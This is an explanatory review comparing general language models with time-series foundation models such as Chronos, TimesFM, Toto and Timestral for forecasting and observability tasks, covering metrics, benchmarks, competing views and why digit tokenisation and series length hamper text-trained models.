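# Language models and time-series data: why training on text transfers poorly, and what that means for AI monitoring

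## Time series, monitoring data and the models applied to them

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity in time order, usually at regular intervals. Hourly temperatures and daily sales are time series, and so are most of the numbers engineers use to judge whether software is working properly. Statisticians have had methods for forecasting such data for many decades, and two other kinds of model have recently come into use alongside them. General models are large language models and vision-language models, trained mainly on text and images, that people now also use to read numerical data. Time-series foundation models are trained on very large collections of numerical series instead. The choice between them matters to organisations that run large computer systems, because they want software to monitor those systems, warn of trouble and help explain it.

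### What a series contains

When a customer opens a page in an online shop, the shop's web service takes some time to respond. Engineers call this delay request latency. A monitoring program might store the average latency in milliseconds every 10 seconds, producing 8,640 values a day. Ten seconds is a common interval in monitoring. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, and 10-second readings made up 47.1% of the internal monitoring data they used.

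Over several months the shop's average latency rises from 140 to 170 milliseconds as its database grows. This slow movement is the trend. Latency also rises every afternoon, when most customers are online, and falls every night. Forecasters call this seasonality, a term they use for any pattern that repeats with a fixed period, even a day or an hour. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each series into a trend, a seasonal part and a remainder, which add up to the measured value. If the trend is at 150 milliseconds and the afternoon adds 30, a reading of 185 leaves a remainder of 5. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) found that seasonality was weakest in data recorded every few seconds or minutes and stronger in hourly and daily data.

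A new software release might raise latency from 150 to 210 milliseconds between one reading and the next and keep it there. A method that expects only slow trends and regular cycles will handle this sudden change of level badly. An anomaly is a departure from a series' expected behaviour, given its history and what it measures, so the change is an anomaly only if the engineers did not know that the release would slow the service down, in which case it is a fault.

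The shop probably runs on many servers, each with its own latency series. Together these form a multivariate series, and each individual series is called a variate. The meaning of a change in one variate can depend on what happens in the others. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pods, the small units in which a service runs. One pod that fails and restarts may not matter, but several that do so at the same moment may point to a critical error. The meaning also depends on what is being measured. A small spike in unauthorised access attempts can be far more serious than a brief spike in latency, though the two may look alike on a plot.

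### Metrics, logs and traces

Latency is one of many signals that a running system emits. Observability is the work of gathering these signals and using them to find and repair faults. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used toolkit for making software emit such signals, divides them into metrics, logs and traces. Metrics, the signals that form time series, are numbers aggregated over a period, such as average latency, processor use or error rate. A log is a timestamped message, such as a line recording that a request for the home page began at 13:26:23. A trace follows one request from the gateway that receives it to the service that handles it and then to the database, and records the time spent at each stage.

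Suppose the shop's latency jumps to 400 milliseconds. The metric shows when the jump happened and how large it was. A trace from the same minute might show that the database took 350 of the 400 milliseconds, and the database's log might contain the error message that explains why. Automatic monitoring still usually starts with metrics, because they are compact and numerous. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of separate series in real monitoring systems at millions to billions, too many to train a complex model for each.

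### Four tasks

Forecasting means estimating the next values of a series from its past values, sometimes along with context, which is other information such as a planned sale. The forecast horizon is the number of future values to estimate. The shop's latency is recorded every ten seconds, so a forecast of the next hour has a horizon of 360. A model may return a single number for each step, called a point forecast, or a probability distribution.

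Anomaly detection means marking any stretches of a series that depart from expected behaviour. In question answering, a model receives one or more series with a question in ordinary language, such as "Did the error rate rise before the latency did?", and returns an answer. Root-cause analysis is the search for the component or change that caused a failure. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its book on running large services, distinguishes root-cause analysis from alerting. An alert means that something is broken and somebody should look, while debugging starts from a question like "Our latency just shot up; what else happened around the same time?"

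A model can do one of these jobs well and another badly. If a faulty release doubles the shop's latency, a good forecaster adapts within minutes and correctly predicts that latency will stay at the doubled level. A detector that uses this forecast to define normal behaviour will then stop raising alarms, although the fault is still there.

Unlike forecasting, question answering requires a command of language, and it can require less numerical precision. In conventional tests of anomaly detection, a model must give the exact start and end of an anomaly, but the people who label the data often disagree about both. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick the time closest to the right one.

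Root-cause analysis requires evidence that a latency series does not contain. Latency, database load and error counts may all jump within the same ten seconds, but a model that correctly reports this has not shown which one caused the others. Engineers use traces, logs, the list of recent releases and their knowledge of which components depend on which to find the cause.

### The models

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. At each position in a text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Latency readings of 182, 179 and 185 milliseconds can go into the model as ordinary text.

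A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. Part of the network converts each image into a form that the model can process together with text tokens, so an engineer can give the model a plot of the latency instead of a list of numbers.

A time-series foundation model is a network pretrained on very many numerical series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. Examples include Chronos, TimesFM, Moirai and Datadog's Toto (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues, 2026, *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data*). These models are small compared with large language models. The twelve that Qiao and colleagues tested have between 11 million and 500 million parameters.

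Zero-shot use means applying a model to a kind or source of data it wasn't trained on. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the term covers different abilities in language models and time-series foundation models. Language models transfer to entirely different tasks, so the same model can translate a letter and summarise a log. Time-series foundation models transfer to new series, fields and horizons, but not to new types of problem. For example, such a model may forecast latency for an online shop that opened yesterday but be unable to take a question about it as input.

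### Scoring a forecast

A forecasting method is worth using only if it beats a simple baseline. The usual baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an open textbook on demand forecasting, gives the example of using last Wednesday's figure for next Wednesday. The shop's readings follow a daily cycle, so the forecast for 2:00:10 pm tomorrow is the reading from 2:00:10 pm today.

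The simplest score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome. It depends on the scale of the series, so an average error of 15 is excellent when values are around 2,000 and poor when they are around 30, as another chapter of the textbook, *Error measures*, points out. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2005) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to fix this. MASE divides the forecast's mean absolute error by the mean absolute error that a naive forecast would have made on the past data.

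Five invented latency readings are enough to show the calculation. The first three are the history, and the model has to forecast the last two. For simplicity, the series has no daily cycle, so the naive forecast repeats the latest known value.

| Reading | Measured (ms) | Model's forecast | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 110 | | |
| 3 | 104 | | |
| 4 | 110 | 106 | 104 |
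| 5 | 100 | 108 | 104 |

Within the history, repeating the previous value would have missed by 10 and then 6, an average of 8. The model misses the last two readings by 4 and 8, an average of 6. Its MASE is 6 divided by 8, or 0.75.

A model can have a MASE below 1 and still do worse than the baseline, as it does here. On the same two readings the naive forecast misses by 6 and by 4, an average of 5, so its own MASE is 5 divided by 8, or 0.625, which is lower than the model's. Good methods also often have a MASE above 1, because they forecast many steps ahead while the denominator comes from one-step forecasts. Benchmarks therefore tend to divide a model's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast on the same test data. In the example this ratio is 1.2, and any ratio above 1 means that the model did worse than the baseline. To combine many tasks, Qiao and colleagues take the geometric mean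 of these ratios, so halving the baseline's error on one task and doubling it on another gives a mean of exactly 1.

A forecast can also have a good MASE and be useless for monitoring. Forecasting the median of a series minimises the average absolute error. Many error counts are zero more than half the time, so their median is zero, and a forecast that never predicts an error can get the best score. Qiao and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in practice, where one forecast from TimesFM 2.5 had a favourable MASE of 0.662 but missed the distinct spikes in the series.

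The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges a whole forecast distribution against what happened, and again lower is better. One way to write it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where y is the outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E stands for the average over such draws. The first term penalises distance from the outcome. The second gives back some of the penalty for spread, so that a model gains by stating its real uncertainty. Say that the latency turns out to be 100 milliseconds. A forecast that committed itself to 110 scores 10, the same as its absolute error. A forecast that gave equal chances to 100 and 120 also lies 10 away on average, but its two draws differ by 10 on average, so it scores 10 − 5 = 5.

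### Scoring alarms and answers

Alarms and answers are either right or wrong, so they need other measures. Accuracy, the share of judgements that are correct, can be very misleading when events are rare. Suppose a detector judges 1,000 stretches of the shop's latency, 10 of which contain a real problem. It raises 12 alarms, 6 of which are correct. With 6 false alarms and 4 missed problems, it is right in 990 cases, an accuracy of 99%. A detector that never raised an alarm would miss all 10 problems and have the same accuracy.

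Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 6 out of 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of real problems that the detector catches, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here about 55%. It is high only when both precision and recall are high. The detector that raises no alarms has a recall of zero, so its F1 is also zero. For questions with several possible answers, researchers often compute F1 for each answer separately and average the scores, which gives macro F1. Xie and colleagues report both macro F1 and accuracy.

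### Three forecasting benchmarks

Research on these models repeatedly uses three collections of test data. GIFT-Eval, from Aksu and colleagues, has 97 tasks from 23 datasets in seven fields, including sales, energy and cloud computing. TIME, from Qiao and colleagues, has 98 tasks from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. BOOM, which Cohen and colleagues assembled from Datadog's monitoring of its internal systems, has 2,807 observability series with up to 100 variates each.

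TIME uses fresh data because a zero-shot score is informative only if the test series were absent from the model's training data. Aksu and colleagues acknowledge that the training data of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai partly overlapped with their test data. The benchmarks are also not wholly independent of the models they rank, because Datadog, which makes Toto, built BOOM and employs two researchers who co-wrote the TIME paper.

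## Four views on which model should read a time series

Researchers and companies disagree about which kind of model to use for these tasks. Some think a general language model is enough, because it has learned to continue patterns of every kind. The makers of time-series foundation models think a model has to learn from numerical series, and Datadog thinks monitoring data need their own model. Others expect AI agents, which are language models that work in steps and use tools such as search and code, to choose a small statistical model for each problem and fit it to the data.

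### Language models as general pattern learners

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) treats time-series forecasting as next-token prediction in text. Its method, LLMTime, writes a series out as text and has an existing language model continue it, with no further training.

LLMTime first divides every value by a high percentile of the history, so that very large values don't use extra tokens. Suppose 90% of the shop's recent latency readings are below 200 milliseconds. Dividing by 200 turns readings of 150, 180 and 240 into 0.75, 0.90 and 1.20. Gruver and colleagues used a percentile rather than the maximum so that a few past values would be above 1 and have an extra digit. The model can imitate the extra digit and produce values higher than any in its input.

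LLMTime next writes the numbers as digits. If every number has two decimal places, the decimal point is redundant, so LLMTime drops it. It then puts a space between digits and a comma between readings, so the three readings become "7 5 , 9 0 , 1 2 0". The spaces make GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, split numbers into single digits. Without them, it breaks 42235630 into the tokens 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can give entirely different tokens, which makes arithmetic harder. Meta's LLaMA models already split numbers into single digits, and adding spaces made their forecasts worse.

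The language model then continues the text, one token at a time, until it has written enough readings to cover the forecast horizon. LLMTime repeats this about 20 times and converts the results back into milliseconds. If the first values of the 20 continuations range from 160 to 230 with a median of 185, the point forecast for the next reading is 185, and the 20 values form the forecast distribution.

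Digits also make it possible to calculate the probability the model assigned to any outcome. The string "9 0" stands for all values from 0.90 to 0.91, or from 180 to 182 milliseconds. Its probability is the probability of a 9 times the probability of a 0 after the 9. If that comes to 0.05, spreading it evenly over the two milliseconds gives a density of 0.025 per millisecond. A distribution over digits can have any shape. Latency might be near 150 milliseconds when the shop has a page stored in memory and near 400 when it has to query the database. A distribution over digits can have a peak at each value, whereas a bell curve would put its single peak between them, where readings almost never fall.

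Gruver and colleagues expected the method to work mainly because language models assign higher probability to continuations that follow from simple rules. Countless rules fit any run of numbers, and the complicated ones tend to forecast badly. To test this, they took a noisy series made from x + cos(x) and fitted formulas of different lengths to its first 70%. GPT-3 gave the highest likelihood to formulas that balanced a close fit against complexity. Language models also tend to repeat themselves, which suits a seasonal series. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, the likely next number is 1.0. They can also do simple addition, which is enough to continue the trend 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4 with 5.8.

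On three collections of test data containing 29 datasets, LLMTime had the lowest or second-lowest average error, even though its competitors had trained on those datasets. On Darts, a collection of eight series, it also had the best CRPS. Its forecasts got better as the underlying models improved on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, so Gruver and colleagues expected progress in language models to improve forecasting too.

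One of their results didn't fit this expectation. GPT-4 was far ahead of GPT-3 on language tasks but forecast worse, partly because its tokenizer made it hard to separate the digits. They suspected that the training on human preferences that turns a language model into an assistant also made forecasts worse, because the chat versions of LLaMA-2 usually forecast worse than the versions without that training. They also named limited input length and weak arithmetic as problems. Input length matters a great deal in monitoring. At three or four tokens per reading, one day of the shop's latency takes about 30,000 tokens, and the shop has many other metrics.

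More recent defenders of general models focus less on digits and more on meaning. A language model can read an announcement that a sale starts at noon tomorrow, which nothing in a latency series shows. *Nexus* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), from Google and Pennsylvania State University, argues that time-series foundation models work in a "multimodal vacuum", continuing past patterns and so missing shocks that were reported in the news but had not yet shown up in the numbers. Das and colleagues also think that current language models forecast better than people have recognised, if someone organises the work for them.

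The Nexus system divides the work among several agents. One combines the numbers and the news into a timeline that links each value to its likely causes. Another forecasts the broad course of the series, a third forecasts it step by step, and a fourth merges the two forecasts. Nexus also makes forecasts for past periods, derives guidelines from its errors, and keeps them only if they improve results on a period set aside for testing.

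Das and colleagues tested Nexus on weekly counts of homes for sale in 15 American metropolitan areas and on the weekly share prices of seven companies. All the outcomes came after the language models' knowledge cutoff, so the models could not have memorised them. Nexus matched or beat TimesFM-2.5, Google's time-series foundation model of 2025. On the housing data, organising the work through Nexus cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's average error to 4.0%, from 29.7% when the model was simply told to reason step by step. With Gemini 3.1 Pro the improvement was much smaller, from 4.2% to 3.6%, and on share prices it was close to nothing. This is good evidence that general models can forecast slow, newsworthy series. It is much weaker evidence that they can forecast latency readings taken every ten seconds, because there are far more of those and hardly any news about them.

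### Pretraining on numerical series

In *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Amazon, started from nearly the same idea as Gruver and colleagues. They asked whether good language models should "just work" on time series, since language modeling and forecasting both consist of predicting what comes next in a sequence. They kept the architecture of a language model but trained it from scratch on numerical series converted into tokens, instead of on text.

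The Chronos team tested their model on 27 datasets it had not trained on. It clearly outperformed LLMTime and the statistical models fitted to each series separately, and did about as well as the best neural networks trained on each dataset. The largest Chronos model has 710 million parameters, while LLMTime needs a model the size of GPT-3 or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which the team considered too slow and expensive for practical use. They also tried starting training from a language model's weights instead of random ones and saw no improvement.

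The argument for this approach is that series from unrelated fields have a lot in common. ARIMA, a standard statistical model, usually learns only from the series it has to forecast. If the shop opened two weeks ago, its latency series contains only two weekly cycles, so ARIMA has little to learn from. A model that has trained on thousands of other series with weekly cycles needs less data to recognize this one. *Introducing Timestral* (2026), which presents forecasting models from the French AI company Mistral, argues that a large and varied training set teaches patterns that transfer, even to fields where data are scarce. Google's latest model, described in Jain and Sen's *TimesFM-3* (2026), trained on more than a trillion real and synthetic time points.

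*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from single series to groups. The model infers how several series depend on one another from the history it receives, without training on that group. The team tested it on infectious diseases, economic indicators, ecosystem carbon exchange and river flow, and found that it often matched or beat the methods specialists had developed for each. They conclude that one pretrained model can capture structure that very different systems share.

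In August 2026 TimesFM-3 ranked first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, on TIME and on fev-bench, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks. By mid-October Timestral had taken first place on all three, with 209 million parameters to TimesFM-3's 330 million. Timestral can forecast a day ahead from three weeks of 15-minute readings in 140 milliseconds on an ordinary server processor. For someone with a million metrics to forecast, this speed may matter more than a few points of accuracy. Google and Mistral both make general language models, yet both built separate models for numbers.

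Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reject the idea of a universal model for time series. They call it a category error because "time series" describes a container, not a kind of content. Heart rates, share prices and latency are all numbers in time order, but in their view incompatible processes generate them, and a model trained on all of them at once has a problem with no proper solution. The results on unfamiliar datasets are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this claim, since something evidently transfers. But those results don't rule out that a model trained on one kind of data would do better on that kind.

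### Models built for monitoring data

Datadog took this narrower approach. In *Introducing Toto*, the company's first announcement of its forecasting model, Abou-Amal, Khwaja and Cohen say that language models, which learn from text, images and sound, do not natively understand structured data such as metrics. General time-series models such as Moirai and TimesFM forecast many kinds of series very well, but they struggled with observability data in Datadog's tests.

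The announcement lists several features that make these data hard to forecast. Readings arrive every few seconds or minutes, so a model needs a very long input to cover even one daily cycle. Many metrics are sparse, like an error count that stays at zero for hours. Others are extremely skewed. For example, nearly all of the shop's requests might take about 150 milliseconds, while a few that get stuck might take 30 seconds. The history also contains old outages, which a model shouldn't predict will recur on schedule. Modern systems also start and stop servers constantly, so the set of series keeps changing, and one server's metrics may exist for only an hour.

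Public collections of time series contain little of this, so Datadog trained Toto largely on 750 billion anonymised data points from its own platform. It added public datasets so that the model would work in other fields too. In an early comparison on Datadog's metrics, Toto had a lower error than Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM. Abou-Amal and colleagues expected models like Toto to complement the reasoning and language abilities of general language models.

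*Vertical AI Meets Observability*, a talk about work at Datadog AI Research, turned this into a general argument at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI research conference. Its abstract says that modern AI achieves less in practice than it promises. It proposes "vertical AI", which means fitting the problem formulation, data collection, model design and evaluation to one concrete use. The abstract criticises existing foundation models for genomics, satellite images and time series because they borrow techniques from computer vision and language processing with minimal specialisation. On this view, Chronos and TimesFM are not specialised enough, even though they handle only time series.

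The point about evaluation is probably the most persuasive. A forecast can have a good MASE and still miss the spikes an engineer cares about, so a model that tops a general leaderboard may be a poor choice for monitoring. Whether a specialised model does better is a separate question, and Datadog has an interest in the answer. It sells monitoring, holds an enormous private store of monitoring data, and gains if customers believe that such data require a special model. But few organisations have seen as many metrics, so Datadog is also well placed to notice where general models fail.

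### Agents that fit statistical models

shako (2026), in *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, thinks that all this pretraining on numbers is mostly a dead end. The pseudonymous writer has built forecasts at the US Federal Reserve, Amazon and the payments company Stripe, and expects time-series foundation models to have some limited uses. The future, in shako's view, belongs to "general agentic models doing search over specific forecasting problems". Having searched, the agent would fit something close to a structural time-series model, a statistical model that adds up separate parts such as a trend, a weekly cycle and the effect of a promotion. Each part has a few parameters that a person can read and correct.

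For the shop, an agent might look up the sales calendar and the list of recent releases, then propose one model with a daily cycle and another with both daily and weekly cycles. It would test both on last month's data and keep the better one. The fitted model would produce the numbers in the forecast, while the language model would supply knowledge of the business and write and run the code.

shako's main evidence comes from fev-bench. The essay puts the best models' skill scores at roughly 35–40%, which means that they reduce the error of the seasonal naive forecast by about a third. shako grants that this "is not nothing" but thinks that a real breakthrough would look different. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, define the skill score as one minus the geometric mean of a model's error ratios against the seasonal naive forecast, so a perfect forecaster would score 100%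 and the baseline itself scores zero. Some of their results are as follows.

| Method | Point forecasts | Probabilistic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | 47.3% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.2% | 42.2% |
| CatBoost (decision trees trained on each task) | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| Ensemble of statistical models | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 0% |

shako's "about a third" is right for point forecasts. For probabilistic forecasts, which matter more to anyone setting an alarm threshold, the best model removed nearly half of the baseline's error. The table also allows a comparison with the statistical methods that shako prefers. Chronos-2 was left with 64.5% of the baseline's error on point forecasts and the statistical ensemble with 83.6%, so Chronos-2's error was about 23% lower than the ensemble's. On probabilistic forecasts it was about 34% lower. However, the ensemble ran automatically,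 with nobody to tell it about holidays or promotions, and shako's proposal is that an agent would supply exactly this sort of knowledge. The table therefore doesn't test the proposal directly. Amazon researchers led the work on both fev-bench and Chronos-2.

In the essay, shako argues that the gains are modest because time series lack the deep structure that ever larger models can learn from language, sound and video. He or she cites DLinear, a 2023 model that is little more than a single linear projection but outperformed transformers, the type of network behind language models, on standard long-range benchmarks. Those transformers were trained on each dataset separately, however, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining. When Abou-Amal and colleagues ran a similar comparison on six common datasets, DLinear's average error was 28% higher than that of the pretrained model Toto.

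shako also has an answer to the observation that patterns do transfer between fields. People who assemble benchmarks choose series that are worth collecting, cleaning and publishing, and they leave out those that are hopelessly noisy or explosive. The survivors resemble one another partly because they are all forecastable. A model trained on them has learned about a tame selection of series, and it may do much worse on the rest.

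The selection argument is strong, and it should worry anyone who works with metrics as untidy as Datadog's. The argument from skill scores is weaker, because much of any series is unpredictable and nobody knows how high a score is possible. Chronos-2 removes 35.5% of the baseline's error on fev-bench. If a perfect method could remove only 40%, Chronos-2 has already learned most of what there is to learn, but if the limit is 70%, a great deal of structure is left. Newer models have since scored higher, which suggests that Chronos-2 had not reached the limit.

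Rob Hyndman, the statistician who helped devise MASE, shares some of shako's scepticism in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026). He accepts that foundation models have changed how organisations produce forecasts, since one model can now serve thousands of series without tuning, but he doesn't think they have yet been shown to be more accurate in general. He says too many papers compare them with badly tuned statistical models or leave out the simple combinations of models that have long done well. He advises organisations to test on their own data and to consider running costs and ease of explanation as well as error. Unlike shako, he makes no prediction about agents.

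### Where the views part

The views differ partly on whether training on language helps a model forecast numbers. Gruver and colleagues thought it did, because a preference for simple rules and repetition suits time series. The Chronos team's attempt to start from language-model weights suggests otherwise. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems built around language models, finds no established advantage for language models in extending numerical sequences. It also cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several such systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

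A model can be better at extending a series than at interpreting it. Gruver and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code for several functions and a series that one of them had produced, and asked which function it was. GPT-4 did better than chance when it reasoned step by step, but it was better at continuing such series than at identifying their source. Das and colleagues rely on general models to interpret numbers in the light of news, and shako's agents would have to recognise a weekly cycle or a change of level, or at least run the right test for it, before they could choose a model. If general models misread series, neither proposal is likely to work well. This matters less for Chronos and Timestral, which only have to forecast.

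People who favour numerical pretraining disagree about how much the source of the data matters. Mistral and Google rely on breadth, Datadog relies on having the right kind of data, and Dai and colleagues think mixing data from different fields is a mistake. A model for tables of data, such as spreadsheets, produced a result that is awkward for all of them. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), it came sixth of 29 methods on fev-bench with no fine-tuning on time series, using only calendar and seasonal features derived from each series. Monitoring might be different, because Shchur and colleagues left out of fev-bench all data recorded more than once a minute, which excludes the ten-second readings common in monitoring.

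Finally, context and tools may make up for whatever general models lack in numerical skill. On the 42 fev-bench tasks that include additional variables that change over time, such as promotions or weather, Chronos-2 scored 47.0% with those variables and 40.9% without them. But Chronos-2 is a numerical model, and it received this context as numbers or categories. Language models have an advantage when the relevant facts exist only as text, in release notes or a colleague's message, and Xu and colleagues consider such evidence most valuable before its effects appear in the measurements. The two kinds of model can also be combined. Mistral suggests running Timestral continuously on a factory's sensors and, when it detects an anomaly, using language-model agents to search maintenance records and shift logs for the cause. The language model then does no forecasting, but the engineers still depend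 on it for the diagnosis.

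## Why training on text leaves models weak on numerical series

Researchers have proposed several reasons why general models struggle with numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) lists how numbers are split into tokens, how models represent tokens and their positions, and the makeup of the training text. Parker, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *TsLLM*, add the length of a series written out as text. Other possible causes are the training objective and attention, the central operation of the transformer. The remedy depends on the cause. Engineers can change an input format or add training data, but if transformers are unsuited to time series, a general model built on one will stay weak regardless of its training data.

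### How numbers become tokens

Suppose the shop's latency climbs through 998, 999, 1000 and 1001 milliseconds. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-5's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, cuts every run of digits into groups of three from the left, leaving any remaining digits in a shorter last group. The reading 999 is therefore one token, but 1000 is "100" followed by "0", so it begins with the same token as 100. The first tokens of the four readings are 998, 999, 100 and 100, which looks more like a sudden drop in latency than a steady rise.

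The model receives an identification number in place of the digits in each token. This number is unrelated to the token's value, and the model uses it to look up a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token during training. Nothing in this design puts the vector for 999 near the vector for 998, so the model has to learn from examples that the two stand for almost the same quantity.

Some tokenizers merge characters that often occur together, so 12345 might be a single token while 12346 becomes 123 and 46. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, Qwen and the early Llama models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Splitting into single digits is more regular, but numbers still need another token at each power of ten. *Categorical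 Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists two tokens for 99 and three for 100 in Gemma and Qwen, while Llama 3 uses one token for each number.

*IGC* (2025) describes another drawback of grouping from the left in Llama 3.1, which is that a group's value depends on how many digits follow it. The token 123 stands for 123 thousand in 123456 and for 1.23 million in 1234567, so a model can't determine its value without the length of the whole number.

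Bie and colleagues at Google tested how this affects addition. They asked six language models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model got worse as the numbers got longer. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group. Many wrong answers matched the sum you would get if one number were shifted sideways before adding. The most common shift was three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place for Gemini and Gemma. Bie and colleagues attribute this pattern to the tokenizers. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites an improvement of up to 20% in integer arithmetic from adding commas every three digits, counted from the right.

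This is good evidence that tokens affect arithmetic, though single-digit tokens don't solve the problem, since most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were also misalignments. The evidence is less relevant to monitoring, because latency readings rarely have 20 digits and models handle short numbers far better. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 got only 0.24% of additions wrong when both numbers were below 500. Letting a model run code also removes most of the errors, though Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes failed to use its code tool or miscopied the result.

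Kadlčík and colleagues also offer the best objection to the idea that language models have no sense of a number's size. They studied models that have a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999. For each model, they trained a probe, a small program that predicts a number's value from its vector. They trained it on most of the number tokens and tested it on the rest. In almost all the models, it recovered the exact value nearly every time. Earlier probes had done worse because they were built to find a straight line along which the vectors lay in order of size. The models had instead learned to represent numbers with waves of different lengths, which together identify each number.

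In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe failed on four tokens: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted only those four tokens' vectors to fit the wave pattern, and the model's error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Imprecise vectors can therefore cause mistakes, but they are rare. One model, OLMo 2 32B, did arithmetic well without the wave pattern, so the pattern isn't necessary for arithmetic.

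These results concern single tokens in isolation. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) also probed six models as they processed numbers in ordinary sentences about times, medicine and cooking. In most cases the probes recovered the correct value more than 90% of the time. The values were easier to extract from the middle layers than from the first and last.

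Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) used a similar method on whole series in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. They gave Llama-2-7B a series as text and examined its internal state just before it wrote the first digit of its forecast. From that state, a probe predicted the order of magnitude of the coming number more than 90% of the time, even though the model writes one digit at a time and the number's length isn't fixed until it ends. The probe also predicted the model's uncertainty, measured as the spread of 100 sampled forecasts. However, the probe was predicting what the model would write, and a model can have a clear internal representation of a forecast that is inaccurate.

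Text-trained models thus seem to turn awkward tokens into usable quantities most of the time. It is less clear whether they can do this for thousands of readings at once and still notice the pattern. *Speaking Numbers to LLMs* (2026) suggests that the token format limits them. Its method, TempoWave, skips the tokeniser and converts each reading into a vector built from wavelets, short waves at several scales, so that nearby values get related vectors. An otherwise standard language model forecast better with these vectors than with tokenised numbers on a range of benchmarks.

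### What a series costs as text

Length is a harder problem to fix than spelling. According to Parker and colleagues, each reading takes four to eight tokens, including the comma or space after it. Time-series models often take in a block of consecutive readings, called a patch, as one unit. TsLLM, a language model that Parker and colleagues extended to accept series directly, uses patches of 32 readings.

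The test series that Xie and colleagues took from Datadog's incidents have up to 2,283 variates, and the median length of a variate is 367 readings. A series with 2,283 variates of 367 readings each would have 837,861 readings, or about 3.4 million tokens at four tokens per reading. If the readings were grouped into patches of 32 readings, each variate would need 12 patches, and the whole series about 27,400.

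| Data | Readings | Tokens as text | Patches of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variates of 367 readings | 3,670 | about 15,000 | 120 |
| One day of the shop's latency | 8,640 | about 35,000 | 270 |
| Heart recording, 12 leads for 10 seconds | 12,000 | 84,000 | 384 |
| 2,283 variates of 367 readings | 837,861 | about 3.4 million | about 27,400 |

The 84,000 tokens for a heart recording come from Parker and colleagues' own data, which works out to seven tokens per reading. The other rows use an assumed four. A model that accepted a million tokens could process less than a third of the largest series. Computation also grows faster than length, because standard attention compares every token with every other. About 120 times as many units require roughly 15,000 times as many comparisons.

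The largest series is an extreme case. The median number of variates in the same collection is 10.5, and ten variates of median length take up about 15,000 tokens, which many models can easily accept. An engineer can shrink a larger series by averaging the readings over longer periods or selecting the variates that matter. But averaging may hide a brief spike, and selecting variates requires some idea of where the fault lies, which is often what the engineer wants the model to find.

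### The training objective

Training a language model reduces its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The probabilities of the other tokens affect the loss only by leaving less probability for the correct one.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, ignores how far a wrong number is from the right one. Suppose the next latency reading is 100, and two models each give 100 a probability of 10%. The first puts the other 90% on 99, and the second puts it on 900. Both have a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which penalizes distance, is 0.81 for the first model and 648 for the second. Splitting numbers into digits doesn't help, because the losses for the digits of 100 add up to the same total. In slides for a talk on TsLLM, Parker and colleagues call this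 kind of loss inefficient for numbers.

Chronos scales each series, sorts the values into bins and treats each bin as a token. It then trains with the same kind of loss as a language model, which penalizes missing by one bin as much as missing by a thousand. Chronos still forecast unfamiliar series well in the tests in its own paper, so the loss is probably not the main obstacle.

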